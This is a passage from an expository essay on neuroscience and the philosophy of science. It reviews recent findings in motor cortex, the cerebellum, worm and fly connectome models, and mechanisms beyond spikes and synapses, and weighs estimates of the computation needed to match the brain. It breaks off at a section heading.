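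Some philosophers reply that past scientists are a poor guide to present ones, because far more people now work on each question, with better instruments, and so probably search possible theories more thoroughly. Stanford has answered that science may have become more conservative, because peer review and large grants favour work that extends accepted ideas. It is hard to say who is right, since nobody can count the theories a field has failed to think of.

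A different reply seems stronger for premise 2. Stanford's examples are theories that later scientists replaced, but scientists can replace a theory and keep most of its parts. Most neuroscientists once found it ridiculous that the brain predicts the results of its commands. When they came to accept the idea, they changed their account of what neurons compute but didn't need a new kind of neuron or signal. Stanford's history is therefore a problem for premise 2 only to the extent that surprises about movement turn out to be new kinds of process rather than new arrangements of known kinds.

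### A network hidden in motor cortex

In 1995 the philosopher Paul Churchland wrote that scientists had the resources to explain how motor cortex, the cerebellum and the spinal cord "conduct an orchestra of muscles". Gold and Stoljar, who quote him, say he concedes elsewhere in the book that such claims are hyperbole. Within thirty years, researchers had revised the standard picture of two of those three structures.

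The first revision concerned primary motor cortex. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield began to map it in the 1930s by stimulating patients' brains during operations and noting which part of the body moved. Textbooks turned his results into a continuous map of the body along a strip of cortex, from the feet to the face. In *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex* (2023), Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues found that other regions interrupt the map.

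The researchers scanned a few people at rest for between about 3 and 30 hours each. Activity in a resting brain rises and falls, and regions that work together tend to rise and fall together. The researchers chose a point on the strip, looked for places elsewhere in the brain whose activity matched it, and moved to the next point. Points in the foot, hand and mouth areas matched the same area on the other side of the brain and the neighbouring cortex that handles touch. Three regions between these areas matched one another and a network involved in controlling actions. All seven of the heavily scanned adults had these three regions.

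Two of the participants also performed 25 different movements in the scanner. The three regions showed at least some activity during most of them. In a separate task, the regions were more active while the person planned a movement than during the movement itself. In a preprint, *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*, Sadiq and Waugh (2026) report a similar result, with activity 3.4 times greater during the cue to move than during the movement.

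Signs of this network had existed for decades. When surgeons stimulated the motor cortex, some patients felt an urge to move while knowing that they were still. Often the stimulation had no effect, and surgeons historically did not document those attempts. When Gordon and colleagues re-analysed a recent set of stimulations, they found an area where stimulation had never produced a movement in anyone, and it coincided with the middle of the three regions. Averaged scans of thousands of people also contained the pattern, but it was easy to see only once people knew to look for it. Scientific American's *Scientists discover brain network that may cause Parkinson's disease* reports that Hesheng Liu's team in Beijing had noticed the strange patterns too.

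The network is a newly found arrangement of known parts. The scans could hardly have revealed a new kind of process, because they measured blood oxygen in blocks 2.4 millimetres wide, each containing a great many cells. The arrangement still matters in practice. *Parkinson's disease as a somato-cognitive action network disorder* (2026), which used clinical data from 863 people, links Parkinson's to unusually strong connections between this network and structures below the cortex. Magnetic stimulation was twice as effective when doctors aimed it at the network instead of at the areas that control particular body parts.

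### Extra climbing fibres in the cerebellum

The other revision concerned Purkinje cells, the neurons that carry all the output of the cerebellum's cortex. Each has a large tree of dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. In a mouse, tens of thousands of weak inputs carry information about the current situation to the cell. A much stronger input, the climbing fibre, comes from the brainstem and is thought to signal errors. According to the standard theory, the cell learns when weak inputs that were active just before an error lose strength. For half a century, neuroscientists held that each adult Purkinje cell had exactly one climbing fibre.

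Silas Busch and Christian Hansel challenged this rule in a 2023 paper, which Busch (2024) reprints in his dissertation. They classified about 8,000 Purkinje cells in tissue from people and mice. About 96 per cent of the human cells had more than one main dendrite, compared with about half of the mouse cells. They then stimulated climbing fibres in slices of mouse cerebellum while recording from 159 Purkinje cells. Of the 24 cells that received more than one fibre, 23 had several main dendrites. In live mice, different branches of the same cell sometimes responded to different whiskers.

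The 2023 evidence for extra climbing fibres came only from mice. Busch and Hansel (2025), in *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, looked for them in tissue from human donors. Their stain marked few fibres, so they could classify only 44 cells, from two people. Five cells clearly had several fibres and another 17 may have had them, which gives a range of 11 to 50 per cent of cells. Some apparent pairs could be two branches of one fibre, so even the lower figure is uncertain.

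As with motor cortex, scientists overlooked evidence they already had. More than a century ago, Santiago Ramón y Cajal drew Purkinje cells with several main dendrites. Busch points out that data published from 1997 onwards showed extra climbing fibres on roughly 10 to 20 per cent of adult rodent cells, but none of those papers reported this as a finding. In the University of Chicago's *Complex brain cell connections in the cerebellum more common than believed* (2023), Hansel suggests that scientists who keep picturing one prototype of a cell come to accept it.

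Climbing fibres were already known, so this is another new arrangement of known parts. It may change what the cells compute, because a cell with two climbing fibres could learn from different errors on different branches. A model based on the textbook rule would leave out the extra fibres, but one based on an accurate scan of the connections would include them even if its builders didn't know about them.

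The 2025 paper also describes a structure that was new to its authors, a cluster of small swellings on a single stalk. They found these clusters on all the human branches they examined, but only one of 1,380 contact points in mice was such a cluster. Their microscope couldn't show whether each swelling is a separate synapse. Busch and Hansel suggest that the clusters might combine inputs or help start electrical spikes in the dendrites, which would again be a known process in a new place.

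These two discoveries are weak evidence that surprises about movement are usually rearrangements, because people who study anatomy will mostly make anatomical discoveries. They support Stanford's view of scientists more strongly, because in both cases researchers across a whole field had relevant evidence for decades and didn't see what it meant.

### A computer chip with no missing data

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether more data would solve this problem by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understand. That system was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, early Atari game consoles. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulation can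 run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and it gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

In one experiment, Jonas and Kording copied the way neuroscientists study brain damage by removing each of the chip's transistors in turn and checking whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the others stopped only one or two. The transistors perform simple operations such as addition, and none is specialised for a game, but a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that some are *Donkey Kong* transistors. In another analysis, an algorithm sorted the transistors into several types according to their connections, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

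Neither analysis came close to the explanation that engineering students learn, which is that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out. So scientists can have complete data about the parts of a system and still miss how the parts work together. Brooks had this situation in mind when he wrote of "new mathematics".

The chip is not a counterexample to premise 2, though, because its known parts and connections were enough to run the games. Brown (2014) makes the related point in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* that an engineer who traces a radio's circuit has enough information to reproduce what the radio does. Jonas and Kording also explain why a brain would be harder to reproduce. Every transistor responds to its inputs in the same known way, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, which behave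 partly at random. A perfect map of the brain's connections would not show how each neuron responds.

The simulation also suggests a way to test whether a list of parts is complete. If someone had left out an important kind of component, the simulated chip would probably have failed to run the games. Researchers can apply this test to an animal by building a model from its known parts and checking whether the model behaves like the animal.

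### What a rebuilt animal can prove

Biologists often remove a part of an animal to find out whether the animal needs it. Ijspeert (2026) explains in *Neuromechanical models deepen our understanding of animal motor control* that such experiments can often show that a mechanism is necessary, but rarely that it is sufficient. A neuromechanical model, which combines a nervous system, a body and its surroundings in a simulation or a robot, can show that a set of mechanisms is sufficient. In the 1990s, Örjan Ekeberg and Sten Grillner connected simulated neural circuits to a simulated body of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to study how it controls its speed and direction. Ijspeert's group modelled a salamander and found that adding slow limb circuits to a fast swimming circuit was enough to explain how it switches between swimming and walking.

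A successful model doesn't prove that the animal uses the same mechanisms, or that all of the animal's mechanisms are known. Ijspeert describes animal movement as highly redundant, with several control loops that can do overlapping work, so a model might swim correctly without a mechanism that a real lamprey uses.

Success also means less if the modellers adjusted many settings until they got the right result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why. Let *C* be the claim that the list contains everything the behaviour needs. After a match between model and animal,

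new odds of *C* = old odds × P(match if *C*) / P(match if not *C*)

Suppose that modellers take nearly all their settings from measurements. Their chance of a match is 60 per cent if the list is complete, since some measurements may be wrong, and 10 per cent if it is incomplete. A match then multiplies the odds of *C* by 6. Suppose instead that they can adjust hundreds of settings, which raises the chances to 95 and 80 per cent. A match then multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, because the adjustments could have compensated for a missing part.

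Unlike a match, a mismatch is more informative when the model has many adjustments, because a model that fails despite having plenty of freedom to fit the data gives more reason to suspect that something is missing. In this invented example, a mismatch with few adjustments multiplies the odds of *C* by 40/90, or about 0.44, because a faulty measurement could easily be to blame. With many adjustments, it multiplies them by 5/20, or 0.25. Even then, the mismatch doesn't identify the missing part, and the modellers may have simplified the known parts too much.

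### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has only 302 neurons. In 1986, biologists published most of its connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Even this small map took a long time to finish. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that a major gap had remained in the ventral cord, which contains the motor neurons for most of the body. Earlier attempts to fill it had assumed, without justification, that a few well-mapped neurons were typical of the rest.

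In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested whether signals in the worm travel as the connectome suggests. They used worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds, they activated a single neuron with a brief pulse of light and recorded which others responded. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs passed their strict test for a reliable response.

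They then compared these results with a simulation based on the connectome. The simulation based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and used gene activity to estimate whether the connection would excite or inhibit. The pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more, but the simulation predicted the sizes of the responses very poorly. Its *R*² was below 0, which means it did worse than guessing that every response would be average.

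The connections may have been right and their estimated strengths wrong, so Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor. By the reasoning above, this failure is more informative than the first, although the fitting also relied on simplifying assumptions.

The researchers suspected a kind of signal that a connectome doesn't show. Neurons can release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with which they have no synapse. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't release such chemicals normally. The mutants had a smaller proportion of reliable responses, and their signals fitted the connectome better than those of ordinary worms. Some of the missing signals acted in less than a second, and the researchers propose that they do a similar job to ordinary synapses.

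This is the best example so far of how scientists could detect something missing from a list. Researchers compared a reconstruction with the animal, ruled out one simple explanation for the mismatch, and used a mutation to test another. Biologists already knew about the mechanism the researchers identified, but its speed was surprising because they had expected synapses to carry most of the signalling they could see within 30 seconds. The mutants still fitted the connectome poorly, so these chemicals explain only part of the mismatch. The rest may come from wrong assumptions about how each neuron responds, from variation between worms, or from something nobody has thought of.

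Later models have used the new measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates stimulating core neurons one at a time and compares the responses with Randi and colleagues' map. Without stimulation, the simulated network settles into a state that favours forward movement. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) simulates activity on the wiring diagram and finds that neurons form different groups from those in the measured signals. It notes that its simulations leave out signalling beyond the synapse.

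Randi and colleagues held their worms still, so they tested signalling, not movement. Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, connected a simulated nervous system to a simulated body in fluid. The virtual worm follows a zigzag path towards food, much as a real one does. The team had adjusted the strengths of the connections until the relations between neurons' activity resembled recordings from real worms. The result shows that worm-like wiring can produce worm-like crawling, but with that much fitting it can't rule out that something is missing from the model.

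### The fruit fly

The fruit fly has a far larger brain, and a simpler model of it has done surprisingly well. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated more than 125,000 neurons joined by about 50 million synapses. They treated every neuron as the same simple device. Incoming signals push its voltage *v* up or down, the voltage leaks back towards a resting level *v*₀, and the neuron fires if *v* reaches a threshold:

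τ · d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *v*₀)

Here *g* is the input from other neurons and τ sets how quickly the voltage changes. The effect of one neuron on another depends on the number of synapses between them, the chemical they are predicted to release, and a single number for the strength of one synapse. The researchers took the other settings from earlier measurements and chose only that last number to make the model work.

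To test it, they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar and noted which others became active, including the motor neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube. They also simulated activating or silencing particular neurons, then compared the results with real flies in which experimenters could switch the same neurons on or off with light. They did similar work on the circuit that a fly uses to clean its antennae. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check were correct.

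Because so little was fitted, this is much stronger evidence than the virtual worm's crawling. The model leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and the slower effects of chemicals that spread beyond the synapse, and its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. These omissions seem to matter little for the questions tested, but those questions were fairly easy, mostly about whether a neuron would become active or was needed to start feeding. Randi and colleagues used their simulation to predict the size of the response in every measured pair of neurons, including many with no direct connection. The two scores therefore don't show that a connectome is more informative about flies than about worms. A model with no slow chemical signals would also poorly predict how a fly's feeding changes as it gets hungry.

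Walking requires the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, simulated the cord's connectome and looked for signals from the brain that would start a rhythm in the leg motor neurons. They then removed neurons from the simulation until they had the smallest circuit that would keep the rhythm going. It contained three neurons for each leg, two excitatory and one inhibitory. Walking takes much more than a rhythm in motor neurons, because the legs also have to support the body and adjust to the ground.

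Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, built a detailed virtual fly body that can walk and fly along paths recorded from real insects. The neural network that controls it learned by trial and error in the simulation and doesn't copy the fly's own neural connections. Its success shows that the simulated body can move like a real fly's, but provides no evidence about whether researchers have found every process in a fly's nervous system.

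Joining a connectome model to a body like this one would be a more complete test, but a connectome doesn't show how much force each muscle produces when its motor neuron fires, or exactly what signals the leg's sensors send as it bends. Researchers have to measure or estimate these relations, or train a program to supply them. If a trained program turns rough signals from the simulated brain into smooth steps, it may be doing work that the fly's nervous system does in some other way. A convincing test would set these relations from separate measurements and then have the simulated fly do something that nobody had used to tune the model, such as walking with an injured leg.

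Success with a fly would be some evidence about people, because animals share many kinds of process. Randi and colleagues note, for example, that mammals have the same widespread machinery for releasing chemicals outside synapses. But it couldn't rule out a process that exists only in larger brains, and even mice lack some structures that people have, such as the clusters on human Purkinje cells. Nobody has a connectome of a whole human brain or a way to stimulate its neurons one by one. Researchers will therefore have to test smaller pieces of human movement, such as a reflex or the control of one grip. Each success will support premise 2 only for the movements and lengths of time tested.

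## Candidate mechanisms beyond spikes and synapses

Undiscovered mechanisms can't be tested, so the best available evidence on premise 3, the claim that a machine can reproduce each kind of process well enough, comes from mechanisms that biologists have found but most brain models leave out. The usual simple model, such as the one of the fruit fly's brain, treats each neuron as a point with no internal structure. It omits branching dendrites, drifting chemicals, cells that aren't neurons, timers inside cells and electric fields. Any one of these would stop machines from matching human motor skill only if people needed it for that skill, no machine could reproduce it, and nothing else could do its job.

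### Computation in dendrites

Dendrites, the branches that carry signals to a neuron's cell body, also respond to combinations of signals, which the simple model leaves out. One reason is the NMDA receptor, a channel at many synapses that opens fully only when a signal arrives where the membrane is already excited. Two signals that arrive together on one branch can therefore have a larger effect than the same two signals on different branches.

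If *x* is the signal arriving at a synapse and *w* is the synapse's strength, the output of a point neuron is

output = *f*(sum of all *w* · *x*)

where *f* decides whether the total is enough to fire. A neuron with active branches applies another rule, *g*, to each branch before it adds the results:

output = *f*(*g*(sum on branch 1) + *g*(sum on branch 2) + …)

Suppose inputs A and B arrive on one branch and C and D on another, and a branch responds only if both its inputs are active. The neuron then fires for A with B, or for C with D, but not for A with C or B with D. A point neuron can't do the same, whatever the strengths of its inputs. A + B and C + D would each have to reach the threshold, so the four strengths would add up to at least twice the threshold. But A + C and B + D would each have to fall short, so the same four strengths would add up to less than twice the threshold.

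Animals may use calculations inside single neurons to control movement. A locust jumps away from an approaching object, and Carlsmith reports that researchers think one neuron involved uses its dendrites and cell body to add, multiply and take logarithms. A program could do that arithmetic without simulating the neuron. In a study of live animals, dendrites produced five times as many spikes as cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as many during exploration. Producing spikes takes energy, so the dendritic ones probably do something useful.

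David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) measured how complicated a whole cortical neuron is by training artificial neural networks to imitate one. The details here come from Carlsmith, who used their 2020 preprint. The networks imitated a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large cortical neuron, because nobody can control all the synapses of a living neuron at once. The researchers gave the model random inputs and compared its output with the network's, millisecond by millisecond. A network with seven layers, each 128 channels wide, explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage. It also predicted the spikes almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate it.

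The larger network performs about 9 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond it simulates. The first layer accounts for 5.7 million of them, because it handles 35 time-steps of each of the cell's 1,278 inputs in 128 channels. The other six layers account for 3.4 million. The total is roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second if multiplications and additions count separately. Simulating each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons with such a network would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second.

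If the detailed model is a fair copy of a real cell, this result rules out dendrites as a blocking mechanism, because a machine reproduced the cell's behaviour. It also gives an estimate of the computation needed to simulate them, which may be too high, since the researchers themselves expected that someone could find a smaller network. In 2003 another group used only two layers to explain 94 per cent of the variation in the output of a different model neuron, compared with 82 per cent for one layer. Carlsmith adds that a system can be hard to predict without being good at computing, like a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and his colleagues suggested testing neurons more directly by teaching a single living one to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons can do far more than simple models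 allow.

A neuron's branching shape may limit the computation needed to simulate it, because signals on different branches have few ways to interact. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Simulating it as a point neuron takes 1,000 additions and perhaps 10 operations to determine whether it fires, or 1,010 in all. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, with a similar calculation for each branch, raises the total only to 1,120. This advantage disappears if a simulation has to update every branch every millisecond, even when no signal has arrived. With hundreds of branches, that could multiply the computation per neuron by 100 or 1,000.

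### Neuromodulators and the crab's stomach

Neuromodulators are chemical signals that change how neurons and synapses behave, often beyond the synapse that released them. Eve Marder has studied them in the stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 30 neurons that drives the muscles of a crab's stomach. This circuit produces several rhythms with the same wiring, depending on which neuromodulators reach it. Marder writes that neuromodulators reconfigure circuits, "often massively altering their output".

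A single extra number can have this effect in a model. Let *m* be the level of a neuromodulator in the fluid and let each synapse have its own sensitivity *a*, so that its strength becomes

*w* · (1 + *a* · *m*)

If *m* rises from 0 to 1, a synapse with a sensitivity *a* of 1 doubles in strength, while a neighbour with a sensitivity of −0.5 loses half its strength. The ratio of their strengths changes fourfold, although every connection is still in place. A connectome includes neither *m* nor *a*, so it can't show which rhythm the circuit will produce.

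People need neuromodulators. In Parkinson's disease, neurons that release dopamine die, and movement becomes slow and stiff. But the crab's rhythms are not hard to reproduce. According to Carlsmith, Marder and her collaborators did so with models that ignore the shape of each neuron and track only the currents through its membrane. One study simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron circuit and found that very different settings could give much the same rhythm. A machine therefore doesn't have to match a particular crab's settings. The same finding makes it hard to work backwards from the rhythm to the settings, because so many combinations fit.

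Marder told Carlsmith that most models can't yet move smoothly between rhythms as the animal does. This known gap is important for skilled movement, since a person walking across a room keeps changing speed. People building an emulation would need to know how the animal does it, but a robot's designers could program the change of gait directly.

Simulating most neuromodulators also seems to take little computation. A molecule's diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so crossing 100 micrometres of brain takes about 25 million times as long as crossing the 20 nanometres of a synapse. A neuron may fire about 400 times before it releases a single packet of neuropeptides, a type of signalling molecule. These molecules affect whole groups of neurons, and one review that Carlsmith cites calls them "public announcements". A simulation can track such a signal with few numbers and update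 them rarely. However, some of the worm's signals beyond the synapse took effect in less than a second, so some signals may need more frequent updates.

### Astrocytes and giving up

Roughly half the cells in the brain aren't neurons. These include astrocytes, star-shaped cells whose fine arms wrap around synapses and blood vessels. Biologists long assumed that astrocytes mainly kept neurons supplied and healthy. In 2019, Yu Mu and colleagues found that they also help young zebrafish decide when to stop swimming.

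The researchers held each fish still and projected scenery around it that moved as if the fish were going forward whenever it tried to swim. When they stopped the scenery from responding, the fish swam harder for a while and then gave up. Neurons that release the neuromodulator noradrenaline were active when a swim failed, and calcium built up in the astrocytes as the failures continued. The astrocytes then activated a circuit that suppresses swimming. Fish gave up less when the researchers disabled the astrocytes, and stopped swimming when the researchers activated them. The paper concludes that astrocytes accumulate evidence that the current action isn't working, and that this is "a computation critical for behavior".

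A leaky counter like the one for the wet glasses does something similar. Suppose, with invented figures, that each failed swim adds one unit to a total *A*, which drains away over about 20 seconds:

d*A*/d*t* = *r* − *A*/20

Here *r* is the number of failures per second, and the fish gives up when *A* reaches 10. At one failure per second, it gives up after 14 seconds. At one failure every three seconds, *A* levels off below 7 and the fish never gives up. A robot pulling at a stuck drawer also needs such a rule, and a programmer can write it in a few lines.

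Nobody has shown that people would lose motor skill without such signals from astrocytes. The signals could be fast enough to matter, since some astrocytes respond about 120 milliseconds after nearby neurons, which is as quick as people's visual corrections. Other astrocyte signals take seconds. Energy use suggests a smaller role than that of neurons, as Carlsmith cites an estimate that the average non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. He also notes that textbooks long gave the brain ten of these supporting cells for every neuron, when the true ratio is about one to one. Researchers were wrong about the number of these cells for a long time, so they may still be wrong about what the cells do.

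### Timing inside a single Purkinje cell

In most theories of learning, the brain stores what it learns in the strengths of its synapses. Work on the cerebellum suggests that a single cell can also store a time interval internally. The evidence comes from eyeblink conditioning, in which an animal hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on the eye. After many repetitions, the animal learns to blink just before the puff is due, for intervals from about 100 milliseconds to seconds.

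Purkinje cells control this blink by pausing their firing. *Kir3 channel blockade in the cerebellar cortex suppresses performance of classically conditioned* explains that they normally fire 50 to 100 times a second, which holds back the neurons that close the eyelid. When a trained cell pauses after the tone, the lid closes. *Flow of Time* describes the usual kind of explanation for the timing of this pause, in which the tone sets off changing activity in a large population of granule cells, the small neurons that supply most of the Purkinje cell's input. Different granule cells are active at different moments, so the Purkinje cell only has to learn which ones are active when the puff comes.

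In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014) removed that source of timing. They worked with ferrets and replaced the tone with electrical stimulation of the parallel fibres, which carry the granule cells' signals to the Purkinje cell, and the puff with direct stimulation of the climbing fibre. The parallel-fibre input had no pattern that could mark the passing of time, but the Purkinje cell still learned to pause at the right moment. According to *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements*, the pause was deepest 75 milliseconds before the expected climbing-fibre signal, whatever the training interval. After training at 300 milliseconds, for example, it would be deepest at 225.

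The team used a drug to block the effect of neighbouring inhibitory cells, which might have supplied the timing, and the pause remained. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* reports that blocking a single type of receptor on the Purkinje cell, mGlu7, stopped the parallel fibres from triggering the pause. It argues that the cell itself measures, stores and plays back the interval. *Absence of Parallel Fibre to Purkinje Cell LTD During Eyeblink Conditioning*, a study of twelve ferrets, reports that the training didn't produce the synaptic weakening that the standard theory predicts.

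No one knows how a cell might do this. One idea in *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* is that the input starts a chain of chemical reactions and that training selects molecules that keep certain channels open for the right length of time. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses of Purkinje* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a mechanism that works separately in each synapse. A Purkinje cell receives input from about 200,000 parallel fibres, so under this mechanism each cell could have to store a great many intervals.

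In the ferret experiments, the researchers had disconnected most of each animal's brain and supplied the inputs with electrodes. The results show what the cell can do under those conditions, but a healthy ferret may rely more on timing from the network. *Representations of Subsecond Duration-Based Timing by Complex Spike Synchrony in Cerebellar Purkinje* (Goldstein, Brown and Raman, 2026) reports that the synchrony of complex spikes across Purkinje cells represents duration. Complex spikes are the large responses that climbing fibres cause. The team recorded from hundreds of Purkinje cells at a time in awake mice while puffs of air hit the whiskers at intervals of 100 to 900 milliseconds. Complex spikes became about five times more likely some 35 milliseconds after a puff. If synchrony does represent duration, groups of cells carry information about time in addition to whatever each cell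 stores.

Of all the candidates, the Purkinje timer comes closest to the new kind of process that would make premise 2 false. It would also be easy to miss, because two ferrets that had learned different intervals might have the same connectome, and an emulation built from either map would lose the learned timing. But the timer is a poor candidate for a blocking mechanism. *Flow of Time* reports that damage to the cerebellum impairs people's timing of movements shorter than a second, so people need some source of accurate timing. Machines already have one, since any digital controller contains a clock that can count off 225 milliseconds. Researchers can also imitate the cell more closely without knowing exactly which molecules are responsible, as *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* and *A model for time interval learning in the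 Purkinje cell* try to do.

### Electric fields between neurons

Active neurons create weak electric fields in the fluid around them. These fields affect other neurons without a synapse, an effect called ephaptic coupling. Carlsmith describes a 2019 experiment by Chiang and colleagues on tissue from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. They separated the tissue into two pieces, and slow waves of activity still crossed from one to the other. When the researchers cancelled the electric field, the waves stopped crossing.

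The effect on a single neuron is small. In another experiment, such fields changed neurons' voltage by less than half a millivolt. A typical neuron's voltage has to rise about 15 millivolts from its resting level before it fires, so the field supplies at most about 3 per cent of the rise needed. That can still change when a neuron fires if it was already about to. But in a living brain, each neuron constantly receives other signals that may mask the field's effect. Nobody has established that healthy brains use ephaptic coupling for anything, so it hasn't met even the condition that people need it.

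A computer could include the fields, because they follow well-understood physics. In a uniform fluid, a current *I* produces a voltage at distance *r* of

*V* = *I* / (4πσ*r*)

where σ is how well the fluid conducts. The expense depends on the detail. Applying this formula to every pair of neurons would mean 10²² calculations for each time-step, or 10²⁵ a second with steps of a millisecond. Alternatively, a program could divide the brain's volume of about 1.2 litres into cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide and work out one voltage for each. There would be 1.2 billion cubes. At 100 operations per cube per step, the total is about 10¹⁴ operations a second, some 80 billion times less than for the pairs. The cheaper method is good enough only if finer differences in the field don't matter. They probably don't, because the fields come from many neurons at once and act on many at once.

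### What it would cost to match the brain

None of these mechanisms looks impossible to reproduce, but reproducing them all might take too much computing. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts about how much computing would be enough to match the brain. His main method, like Erdil's, starts from the number of synapses and how often each one receives a spike, but he uses lower average rates, between once every ten seconds and once a second. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second. The simplest model needs one operation per spike, and allowing 100 leaves room for more complicated synapses, so the range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

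The model must also work out when each neuron fires, and the cost depends heavily on how it does so.

| Model of one neuron | Operations per time-step | Length of time-step | Operations a second for 10¹¹ neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking neuron | 13 | 1 ms | About 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the currents through the membrane | 120 | 0.1 ms | About 10¹⁷ |
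| Beniaguev's seven-layer network | About 2 × 10⁷ | 1 ms | About 2 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley equations include more detail than the brain's tasks require, so he keeps 10¹⁷ operations a second as his upper figure. He guesses that learning takes no more than 100 operations per spike at a synapse, partly because many of the changes it involves are slow. He expects neuromodulators, astrocytes, electric fields and any undiscovered signals to add little. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough for the brain's tasks, given the right software, and he puts the chance that they require more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

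The allowance for undiscovered signals is the weakest part of the estimate. It rests mainly on Carlsmith's impression that computational neuroscientists regard everything beyond spikes and synapses as secondary. Anthony Zador, one of the experts he consulted, doubted that any major parts of the brain remain undiscovered after so much research. But Carlsmith warns that scientists rarely build theories around things their instruments can't detect, and that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards lower figures.

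Another of his methods doesn't depend on knowing the parts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Hidden mechanisms have to share the same 20 watts. This is not quite a limit on the computer, because an operation on a computer isn't the same as an erased bit, and a process that costs the brain almost nothing can be expensive to simulate. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, though he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would take more computing than it suggests.

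His estimate could also be far too high. Suppose someone who didn't understand the V100, an older Nvidia processor, estimated its power by counting one operation per transistor per clock tick. With 20 billion transistors, they would get 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, about 200,000 times what the chip can do. Counting spikes and synapses could be a similar mistake if the brain uses large groups of neurons to represent a single quantity reliably.

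Estimates of the computation needed to match human movement probably can't leave out the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. Carlsmith includes it, even though a few people born without one think almost normally, because he suspects that tasks such as calligraphy and neurosurgery depend on it. His figures cover only the brain's share of a task, so a robot would also need a suitable body.

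### A much higher estimate

In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that older estimates of the brain's computing power relied on outdated neuroscience. He pointed to dendritic spikes, which he thought made a single neuron similar to a small image-recognition network. He estimated about 10²¹ operations a second, a million times Carlsmith's central figure, and concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. He called his figure a lower bound because it left out the work of proteins and genes inside the cell. By 2021 he was saying that human-level AI would be physically impossible on classical computers.

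The figure is the product of several numbers:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 200 steps a second × 10,000 synapses × 250 dendritic branches × 25 combinations of past moments ≈ 10²¹

Multiplying synapses by branches overcounts the calculations needed, because each synapse sits on only one branch of the neuron. A program can add up the synapses' inputs on each branch and then combine the branches, which takes about 10,000 + 250 steps instead of 10,000 × 250. That alone makes the figure about 240 times smaller.

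The factor of 25 is also doubtful. It accounts for lasting effects by pairing each of the last five moments at a synapse with each of the last five on a branch. A program could instead update a running total at every step, as in the leaky counter for the zebrafish. Without the extra pairings, the estimate drops to about 2 × 10¹⁷. Most synapses are silent at any given moment, so skipping the silent ones would reduce the estimate by perhaps another factor of ten, to 2 × 10¹⁶.

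The arithmetic shows that dendritic spikes alone don't justify 10²¹. The final number isn't a new estimate of the brain's power, because it keeps the rest of Dettmers's assumptions. One of them is the rate of 200 steps a second, which he bases on how often neurons fire, and Carlsmith thinks they fire at least 200 times less often. Dettmers's figure of 10²¹ could still be right if proteins or genes do a great deal of fast computing, but he didn't try to estimate how much they do.

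### Adding a hidden mechanism to the bill

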